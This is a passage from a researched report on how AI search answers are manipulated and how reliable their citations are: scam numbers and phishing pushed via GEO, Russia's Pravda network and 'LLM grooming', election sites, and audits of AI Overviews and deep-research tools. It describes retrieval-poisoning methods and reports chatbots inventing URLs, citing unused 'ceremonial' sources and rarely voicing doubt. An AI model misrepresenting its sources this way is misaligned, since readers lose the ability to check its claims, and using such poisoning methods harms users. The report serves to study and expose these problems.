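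A scammer's phone number can end up in an AI answer even if the scammer wasn't targeting AI tools. Criminals have planted fake numbers in search results for years, and an AI summary written from those results can repeat them. In one case, Graphika, a company that sells analysis of online networks, found that scammers had used ordinary search engine optimization to promote fake support lines for payment services such as Venmo and Cash App. An AI summary then recommended one of the numbers to people who wanted help with Apple Pay. Graphika describes the campaign as an attack on search rankings, and its effect on the AI summary seems to have been incidental.

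Aurascape (2025), which sells security for AI systems, reported what it believes was the first real campaign to target AI tools systematically. Scammers placed fake airline phone numbers on hacked government and university websites, and in YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the products affected. Aurascape says the scammers wanted AI tools to recommend the numbers. That may be true, but the choice of sites doesn't prove it, because being on a trusted site or popular platform also helps a page in ordinary search.

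The largest reported case is a campaign that Israeli security researchers named Dark Sourcery and made public in September 2026. According to mako's *סומכים על התשובות מה-AI?* (2026), the campaign targeted customers of 374 brands, and ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews displayed fake numbers or links. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) says these numbers and links led to fake call centers for airlines, travel sites and banks, including one that posed as Lufthansa's.

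The case for deliberate targeting is stronger here. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026) reports that the scammers used GEO methods intended to make models favor certain sources and present them as reliable. The figure of 374 counts the brands the scammers imitated, not how often customers saw a fake number or how many people lost money.

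AI tools also give wrong phone numbers when no one has planted false ones. In *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive used 178 prompts to ask seven models for brands' contact details. A wrong number could be out of date, belong to another department or be made up. Counting every wrong number as evidence of fraud would therefore greatly overstate the amount of fraud. Seer advises brands to start by correcting their own support pages, which is a kind of work that marketing agencies sell.

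### Phishing pages and fake shops

Phishing pages imitate a real company's website to steal passwords or payment details. Netcraft, a security company that makes its money by finding phishing sites and getting them taken down, reported in August 2026 that GEO could double such a page's chance of getting into an AI tool's answers (Antipov, 2026, *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск*). GEO is aimed at AI tools by definition, so a criminal who used it would be targeting them deliberately. But a doubling matters much more if the chance was already high, and the result doesn't measure how many criminals use GEO.

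Fake shops are harder to classify. *ChatGPT empoisonné* (Baba Aissa, 2026) retells a Guardian investigation from June 2026 into copies of a well-known brand's shop that appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The brand's real website had disappeared, but people were still looking for its products. The outdated terms in Guerra and colleagues' test involve a similar gap, where interest in a subject outlasts the reliable pages about it. A scammer who copied the shop to attract people from Google would have benefited from the same gap.

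TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) attributes similar findings about fake shops in ChatGPT to Ask Silver, a service that checks suspicious websites and messages for its users. Ask Silver has a business reason to publicize scams, but it also sees what its users send in. Such reports can show that fake shops appear in AI answers, but not how common they are, because people send in only what already looks suspicious.

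## Have state propaganda networks changed AI answers through search?

State propaganda has changed some AI answers, almost certainly through search. In October 2026, Gemini and Copilot repeated a false story from a Russia-linked group within a day after it appeared, much too soon for the models to have learned it in training. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether propagandists are deliberately targeting AI tools. They disagree mostly about the Pravda network, the pro-Kremlin websites that DFRLab found in Common Crawl.

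### The Pravda network and LLM grooming

The Pravda network began in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, it had about 150 sites by early 2025, covering 49 countries in dozens of languages. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no reporting of their own. They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

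In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, argued that the Pravda network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. It called this LLM grooming, meaning flooding the web with content in the hope that language models will learn or retrieve it. The group thought Pravda's articles were probably entering training data. DFRLab judged that the network was "almost certainly intended" to shape some models' answers.

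There is less direct evidence of intent than that suggests. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for a different network, made up of fake local news sites, so his remark is weak evidence of what the people who run Pravda intend.

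### NewsGuard's audit

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated Pravda's false stories about a third of the time. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) described the network as "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, so its claim was about search as well as training.

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. One story was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, according to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. They repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according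 to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Some answers that rejected a story still linked to a site that promoted it.

The 33.5% applies only to questions about these 15 stories, not to all chatbot answers or even all answers about Ukraine. The audit also couldn't show that Pravda was responsible for every failure. Because the network copies its material from elsewhere, a chatbot could have found the same story on a Russian state broadcaster's site.

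In June 2024, NewsGuard had tested chatbots on stories from Dougan's sites and found almost the same rate, 32% (Sadeghi, 2024, *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*). The similar figures for two quite different networks suggest that the rate may depend more on how chatbots handle false stories in general than on anything special about Pravda.

### A much lower figure

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran their own test that April and found that chatbots supported false Kremlin claims only 5% of the time. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, in English, from Manchester in the UK and Bern in Switzerland. At each location they ran every question four times on each chatbot, which gave:

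13 questions × 4 chatbots × 2 locations × 4 runs = 416 answers

Only 21 of these supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, linked to a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

The researchers chose three kinds of question, and the links were spread very unevenly among them. The percentages in this table are calculated from the study's counts.

| Kind of question | Number of questions | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
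| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Written to match very specific claims on Pravda sites | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| About well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |

Nearly all the links to Pravda came from Copilot, but most of the support for false claims came from Gemini. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers at both locations, which works out to 14 of the 21 cases of support. Since Gemini rarely or never linked to Pravda, the study can't show where it got the claims. They may have come from other pages, its training data or guesses.

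The effective sample is also smaller than 416. Except for Gemini, chatbots usually gave the same verdict each time they got the same question, so repeating the questions added little information. A different set of 13 questions could have produced a noticeably different result.

### Why the two figures differ

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. But the choice of questions can explain only part of the gap. Even if all 21 failures had come from the five NewsGuard questions, the failure rate on those questions would have been about 13% (21 of 160), still far below NewsGuard's 33.5%.

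Another criticism is that NewsGuard counted answers that repeated a false story with a warning together with answers that endorsed it. It did this in its 2024 audit, where, according to Axios, 152 of 570 answers contained the disinformation outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. NewsGuard reported the combined figure, 31.75%. Excluding the answers with disclaimers would reduce it to 26.7%. If the proportions were similar in March 2025, the same change would lower the 33.5% to about 28%.

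Alyukov and colleagues were more lenient, counting an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the false claim. About ten of the answers that linked to Pravda presented the claim as a matter of "conflicting reports", which could leave a reader thinking it might be true. Counting these would raise the overall failure rate from 5% to about 7%. Only one answer plainly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

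The remaining difference probably comes from which chatbots were tested, how the questions were worded and when the tests were run. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues left out, including Mistral's Le Chat and You.com's assistant. Alyukov's team also ran its test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report made headlines, which gave companies time to react. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions or its coding rules, so outsiders can't work out how much each factor matters.

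A small test that autumn gave a result closer to the lower figure. Alena Radina of the University of Technology Sydney (2025) asked ChatGPT and Copilot about two of the stories in NewsGuard's report, and both chatbots labelled the stories false and linked to fact-checkers. Radina describes the test as anecdotal, and it took place eight months after NewsGuard's report, when the stories had become much better known.

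### Data voids or grooming

Alyukov and colleagues think data voids explain their results better than grooming does. If Pravda had groomed the chatbots successfully, they argue, links to it should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions. Instead, the links appeared only when the question concerned a detail that reliable outlets hadn't covered, such as a specific claim about biological laboratories in Armenia, apparently because the chatbots found little else to use.

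This is good evidence that Pravda has not distorted chatbots' general view of the war, but weaker evidence against grooming through search. Successful grooming would produce the same pattern, because a chatbot is most likely to read a propaganda page when few other pages cover the subject, whatever the page's author intended. The links are also weak evidence about training, because a chatbot that links to a page has usually just retrieved it.

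The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network looking for voids would presumably concentrate on obscure subjects. Even so, publishing 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without any targeting.

The two explanations answer different questions. A data void explains why a chatbot reads a false page, and grooming is one explanation of why someone published it. A simple formula shows how they fit together. If *b* false pages and *g* accurate pages cover a subject, and a tool picks one at random, then:

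P(false page) = b / (b + g)

| | 1 false page | 50 false pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 accurate pages | 1% | 34% |
| 1 accurate page | 50% | 98% |

Flooding the web raises *b*, and a lack of good reporting lowers *g*. The formula overstates the effect of flooding, because search systems can discard duplicates and, in SearchGEO, extra copies of a single page barely increased endorsement.

Someone who invents a story can create a data void and fill it at the same time. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, a fictitious Danish fighter pilot. After Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025, Russian state media reported that Hansen had died there while training Ukrainian forces. Almost nothing else online used the name except pages about a 19th-century immigrant to the United States. You.com's assistant and Meta's chatbot repeated the story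 as fact, though whoever invented the pilot may have wanted to fool people rather than chatbots.

NewsGuard itself has used the idea of data voids. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, its co-chief executive, Crovitz, argues that AI models often have little except misinformation sites to draw on for news. By 2025, both sides agreed that chatbots do well on heavily reported events. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all except China's DeepSeek rejected Russia's denials.

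The disagreement is therefore about how much of the false content in chatbots' answers is due to the Pravda network. In NewsGuard's follow-up audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same kinds of stories, now with links to other unreliable Russian sources. Sadeghi takes this as a sign of how thoroughly the stories have spread. The finding also suggests that many of the answers would have been wrong even if the Pravda network had never existed.

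Pravda might still influence answers indirectly, through sites that people trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Wikipedia pages that cited the network. ChatGPT and Gemini also gave answers containing Pravda material without mentioning the network's links to Russia, even though their sources included reports documenting those links.

### NPR's comparison with search engines

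NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from July 2026, measured how people would have fared with an ordinary search engine, which none of these audits did. Working with NewsGuard, the US broadcaster picked 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. It wrote a neutral question about each story and a leading one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it.

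NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, along with AI summaries from the first three. It judged each AI answer on three points:

- whether it began with an accurate yes or no, or directly challenged the false premise of a leading question
- whether it accurately analyzed the premise or the sources at any point
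- whether it reached the right conclusion

An answer that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other answer counted as "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

NPR compared how often AI tools and search engines failed to challenge a false story at all. It counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often.

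The standard was lenient toward both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passed if it returned one good link among several bad ones, even though a user might not click on it, and this makes the chatbots' advantage more impressive. However, a chatbot's answer that opened with the falsehood and questioned it later didn't count as a complete failure.

Meta AI gave one such answer when NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment there. It attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which never published it. The claim came from a fake video using the magazine's name. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that a warning so far down isn't much of an excuse.

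Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result depends on at most 14 answers.

Google objected to the method, saying that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made similar points and said it continually fixes answers that users flag. The objection about rarity is fair for estimates of how many people see such falsehoods, but it matters less for comparing chatbots with search engines, because both were given the same questions. Rare questions also matter for studying propaganda, because a new false story always starts with few people asking about it.

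### Where the chatbots' sources came from

AI tools linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines did. This suggests that much of the propaganda in AI answers comes from pages that search engines already returned, and that the better chatbots were better at judging those pages. When NPR asked about an online petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media.

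Claude's errors may have had more to do with its sources. State-aligned sites appeared more often in the answers where it failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. Those sites may have misled it, or reliable outlets may not have covered the stories it failed to debunk, leaving it with more state-aligned pages and less to correct them with. In response, Anthropic told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed.

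In a working paper described by NPR, Wack finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, which fits the second explanation. Wack and other researchers have also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories once those articles are in the training data. A reliable article could therefore improve answers both when a search retrieves it and when a later model is trained on it.

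NPR's test was probably easier for the chatbots because NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, and fact-checked stories are likely to have at least some accurate pages about them. Chatbots could fail more often on stories that no one has checked, but those are much harder to include in an audit.

### The effect of scoring rules

Forum AI, a company that tests AI models using panels of experts, reported the most extreme figure in this area after asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, by one of Forum AI's experts, explains that a link to a foreign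 state-controlled outlet could count as a flaw even if the answer was correct.

| Test | Questions about | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, June 2024 | 19 stories from Dougan's sites | Repeating the story, even with a disclaimer | 32% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 stories spread by Pravda | Repeating the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, including three widely debunked ones | Confirming the claim | 5% |
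| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | An error, bias or a poor source | 90% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 stories from Russia, China and Iran | Anything short of a full debunk | About 25% |

These figures can't be combined into a trend. Even NewsGuard's own series doesn't show whether Russian propaganda became more effective, because it covers false claims in the news generally. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that the rate of false answers in that series rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later.

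### Languages with fewer reliable pages

The NPR test and the study by Alyukov and colleagues were both in English, which has the most reporting to contradict a false story. According to Sadeghi, NewsGuard tested chatbots in seven languages in January 2025 and got worse results in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. *The Times* of London and a Nordic research group found that chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Reliable pages are scarcer in these languages, while Pravda can easily add another language because it translates in bulk.

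Search may not be the only cause of the results in Russian and Chinese, since Waight and colleagues found that state media can also slant what models learn in training. NewsGuard's comparison doesn't separate the effects of search from those of training.

A study in Japan found a political slant in AI answers that did not depend on false pages. Miyazaki and Hall asked five AI models from three companies for voting advice, and all five tended to recommend the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters, although other left-leaning parties were available. The researchers trace this to the party's website, which is unusually open to AI tools, while major Japanese news outlets block them. In effect, the party's ordinary campaign material took the place of the missing news coverage.

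### The 2026 US midterm elections

The October 2026 case involved James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Texas. On October 20, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused him of misconduct. Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. More than 850,000 people watched it in the first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

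Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of such conduct. Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overview all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview linked to pages that didn't mention the claim, so the links don't show where it came from. NewsGuard's question had raised the accusation, which may have contributed to the error.

Reliable outlets hadn't yet published a rebuttal, so this was a breaking-news data void, the kind that had been easiest to exploit in Guerra and colleagues' experiment. The Council on Foreign Relations says it isn't clear that Storm-1516 was deliberately targeting AI tools, and the video's large human audience suggests it was aimed at least partly at people.

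Domestic political sites appeared in AI answers more regularly during the same campaign. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT described the Democrat Sean McCann as having the "most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looks like a local newspaper, but it had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

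The security firm VisionHeight linked the Beacon to 36 other sites that promote mostly Democratic candidates. Nobody has established who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign organization denied involvement. Huo found that the sites mostly did not appear in answers from Google's products, so Google's search system had evidently either recognized them or ranked them too low to matter.

One man, Ben Torres Ezrick, controls a site called the Ballot Brief and builds it with AI. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests in which *The Washington Post* found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Copilot cited it in 75%. Both rates are higher than the 12.5% that Alyukov and colleagues found for Pravda on questions written to match its own stories, but they don't show how often the Ballot Brief changed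 an answer or made one false. Claude first relied on voter guides from nonprofit groups, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

One reason may be that the Ballot Brief answers questions that voters commonly ask, while Pravda appeared mainly when someone asked about an obscure false story. Local races also get little news coverage, so anyone who writes about them has little competition. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave only basic facts about him until he added a page of questions and answers to his campaign website. Soon they were connecting his personal history to his policies. Lloyd did this openly and found it easier than he had expected.

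## How reliable are the citations in AI search answers?

AI search tools link to sources so that readers can check what they say. Headlines about whether these citations are reliable often merge four questions:

- Does the link work, and does it lead to the original page?
- Does the page support the sentence that cites it?
- Does every claim have a citation?
- Is the source itself credible?

A tool can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, an answer might call a weedkiller the best on the market and link to a working page that says so. The citation would pass the second test, but fail the fourth if the manufacturer wrote the page.

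### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures for the second and third questions. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

recall = fully supported statements / all statements about the outside world

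precision = (F + P) / N

*N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement. *P* is the number that partly support their statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone.

An answer that cited the entire web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision. An answer with ten statements and a single correct citation would have perfect precision but only 10% recall.

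Suppose an AI search tool answers the lawn question in five sentences:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Fully supported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull dandelions by hand when the soil is damp. | Page A gives this advice. | Yes |
| Keep the grass three inches high and leave the clippings. | Page A gives the height, and page B recommends leaving the clippings. | Yes |
| Clover adds nitrogen to the soil. | The sentence has no citation. | No |
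| Treat crabgrass in early spring. | Page C discusses crabgrass but not when to treat it. | No |
| This weedkiller doesn't harm grass. | Page D, by the manufacturer, makes this claim. Page E is about garden furniture. | Yes |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so recall is 60%. The answer has six citations, counting page A twice. Four of them count as supporting their sentences, so precision is 4/6, or about 67%.

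Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. The sentence saying that clover adds nitrogen to soil is true, but it lowers the score because it has no citation. The weedkiller sentence gets full credit with only the manufacturer's claim to support it.

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat with 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Human annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (citation recall) and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (citation precision).

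Citation precision was lower where people found the answers more helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation is so strong that it presumably compares the averages of just four tools. The researchers suspect that some tools copied sentences from their sources, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

### Broken links and copies

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested the links in AI search answers, and published the results in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked them for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its top three results.

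The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Each query tested whether a tool could identify an article from an excerpt. Few people use the tools this way, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary questions.

The tools rarely expressed doubt or declined to answer, except for Copilot, which declined more often than it answered. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signaled doubt in only 15 of its answers, and it never declined to answer.

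More than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken URLs, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Grok 3 sometimes identified the right article but gave an invented URL for it.

This problem may be much smaller in products that attach links to pages they have already retrieved. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tried to collect pages that AI Overviews cited in spring 2026 and got text from more than 99% of them. But they skipped social media and didn't test other tools.

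A working link can also lead to a copy of an article instead of the original. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of *Texas Tribune* articles for three of the ten excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the publisher. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler. A copy may support an answer as well as the original, so citation precision doesn't measure this problem. But the publisher loses the visit and some of the credit, and blocking the crawler has little effect.

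Copies may also explain how AI search tools identified some articles from publishers that block their crawlers. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the publisher barred Perplexity's crawlers. CJR says this suggests that Perplexity ignored the publisher's wishes, but acknowledges that tools could have found the information on other sites.

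Licensing deals didn't guarantee better citations. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one. The Tow Center ran each excerpt only once on each tool, so repeating the test would probably give somewhat different results.

### Citations in deep-research reports

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search and deep-research systems on 303 questions in August 2025. Of these questions, 168 were about public debates and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

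The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each listed source supported each statement, which took about 80,000 judgments. On a sample of 100, its judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with those of human annotators, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

Their measure of citation accuracy is similar to Liu and colleagues' precision measure. They also counted relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not those statements had citations.

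| System | Accurate citations | Relevant statements without support | Listed sources never cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 0% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 66.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 32.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 51.7% |

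The abstract gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy in deep-research systems. The low end matches the paper's text, which gives 40.3% for Gemini, but the results table gives 50.3%. GPT-5's ordinary search mode falls below the range whichever Gemini figure is correct.

The Perplexity figures are also hard to reconcile. Its average report had about 30 statements and six citations, and three or four of those citations should have been accurate. Yet almost none of the roughly seven relevant statements in each report had any support. Both results could be right if most of the accurate citations were for statements the judge considered irrelevant, but that would be strange.

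GPT-5's deep-research reports had the best citations, but they were about four times as long as its ordinary search answers and contained more unsupported statements on average. Based on the averages, a report had about 124 relevant statements, of which about 15 lacked support. An ordinary answer had about 14, of which eight lacked support.

A long list of sources did not guarantee that a report's claims were supported, either. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per report but never cited two-thirds of them.

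### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Researchers who audited Google's AI Overviews in 2026 found that cited sources failed to support 11%, 33% or about 43% of claims, depending on the audit. The audits used different questions and definitions of support.

The lowest figure comes from Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. Between March 13 and April 21, they sent Google 55,393 trending searches and collected 7,583 AI Overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of every page its overview cited.

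The cited pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages contradicted each other on 1.4%.

The true share of unsupported claims may be lower. The researchers didn't collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, so a claim taken from a video would have counted as unsupported. If these sites supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about live information were also wrongly counted as unsupported, because a cited weather page could change before the researchers saved it.

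The middle figure comes from Oumi, a company that sells technology for building AI models, including ones that check claims. It tested AI Overviews for *The New York Times* using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 AI Overviews contained the right answer. But only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources, and the sources supported 67% of the individual claims. Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder, and objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for.

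*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, based on 3,611 health questions tested in mid-September. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations for testing AI models. In one, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice.

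Oumi's HallOumi model classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. The model was stricter than people, so the researchers corrected for its errors and estimated the true share at 56.7%, with a range of 45% to 69%.

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | Agnoli and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions | Health questions, 44 words long on average |
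| Text that could support a claim | All pages cited in the overview | The passages that Google's links pointed to | The pages cited for that statement |
| Judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi |
| Claims without support | 11% | 33% | About 43% |

The second row probably explains part of the gap. Xu and colleagues gave credit for a claim if any cited page supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. Oumi accepted only the highlighted passages, so it would have rejected a claim supported elsewhere on the same page. Agnoli and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and that of Xu and colleagues mainly to harder questions and a different judge.

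The subject alone can't explain the difference between the two teams' results. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in the health category, the highest share for any subject, though from only 74 AI Overviews. The other team studied the same product's answers about health in the same year and arrived at 57%.

The unit of measurement matters too. If each claim has an independent probability *s* of having support, then the chance that all *n* claims in an answer have it is:

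P(all claims supported) = sⁿ

Sources supported 89% of claims, but they supported every claim in only 41.9% of AI Overviews. An average overview contained 13 claims, so that share would have been about 22% if unsupported claims had occurred independently, but they tended to occur together. A journalist could therefore use the same data to report that sources support 89% of claims, or that 58% of AI Overviews contain at least one unsupported claim.

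Agnoli and colleagues also found that 20.8% of all statements were claims without citations, in addition to the claims whose citations failed. About 9% of the overviews cited nothing. The share was 17.6% for high-risk questions and 6.4% for low-risk ones, but the difference was smaller among shorter questions, which are more like ordinary searches.

An earlier medical audit, SourceCheckup, also compared models' statements with the sources they cited. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper about health misinformation, the audit found that sources didn't always fully support the statements, even when the links worked and the model used retrieval.

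### What journalists found in news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organized the largest test of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed answers in 14 languages. Each broadcaster put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, producing 2,709 usable answers.

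The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). An accurate answer without a link could also have a significant sourcing problem, so news reports about the 45% figure could wrongly suggest that nearly half the answers were false.

Gemini also raised the overall rate considerably. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. It often named a broadcaster as its source but linked to a different site or to nothing. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited its statements to CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

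The study's design may have encouraged this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed this request only in its wording. Users who don't name a preferred source might see less of this behavior.

Finland's Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three of them. One of the other six was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Norway's NRK pointed out that an invented link to its website could make readers think the broadcaster had quietly removed an article.

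In another case, Perplexity treated a lack of coverage as evidence. It found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

### Whether the sources are credible

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from five subjects prone to misinformation. It assessed separately whether sources supported an answer and whether those sources were credible. Perplexity's sources were the most credible, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive subjects.

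All four tools rarely cited unreliable sources, but answers that cited them could rely on them heavily. When Qwen Chat cited an unreliable source, such sources supported about 60% of the answer's factual statements.

Findings seem to conflict on whether Google's AI Overviews cite better sources than its ordinary search returns. Xu and colleagues used website credibility scores from 0 to 1 and found that AI Overviews' sources averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the first page of ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the top five ordinary results and found that the AI's sources did worse on four of six quality criteria, though the differences were small. AI Overviews cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD more often, and academic hospitals and government health services less often.

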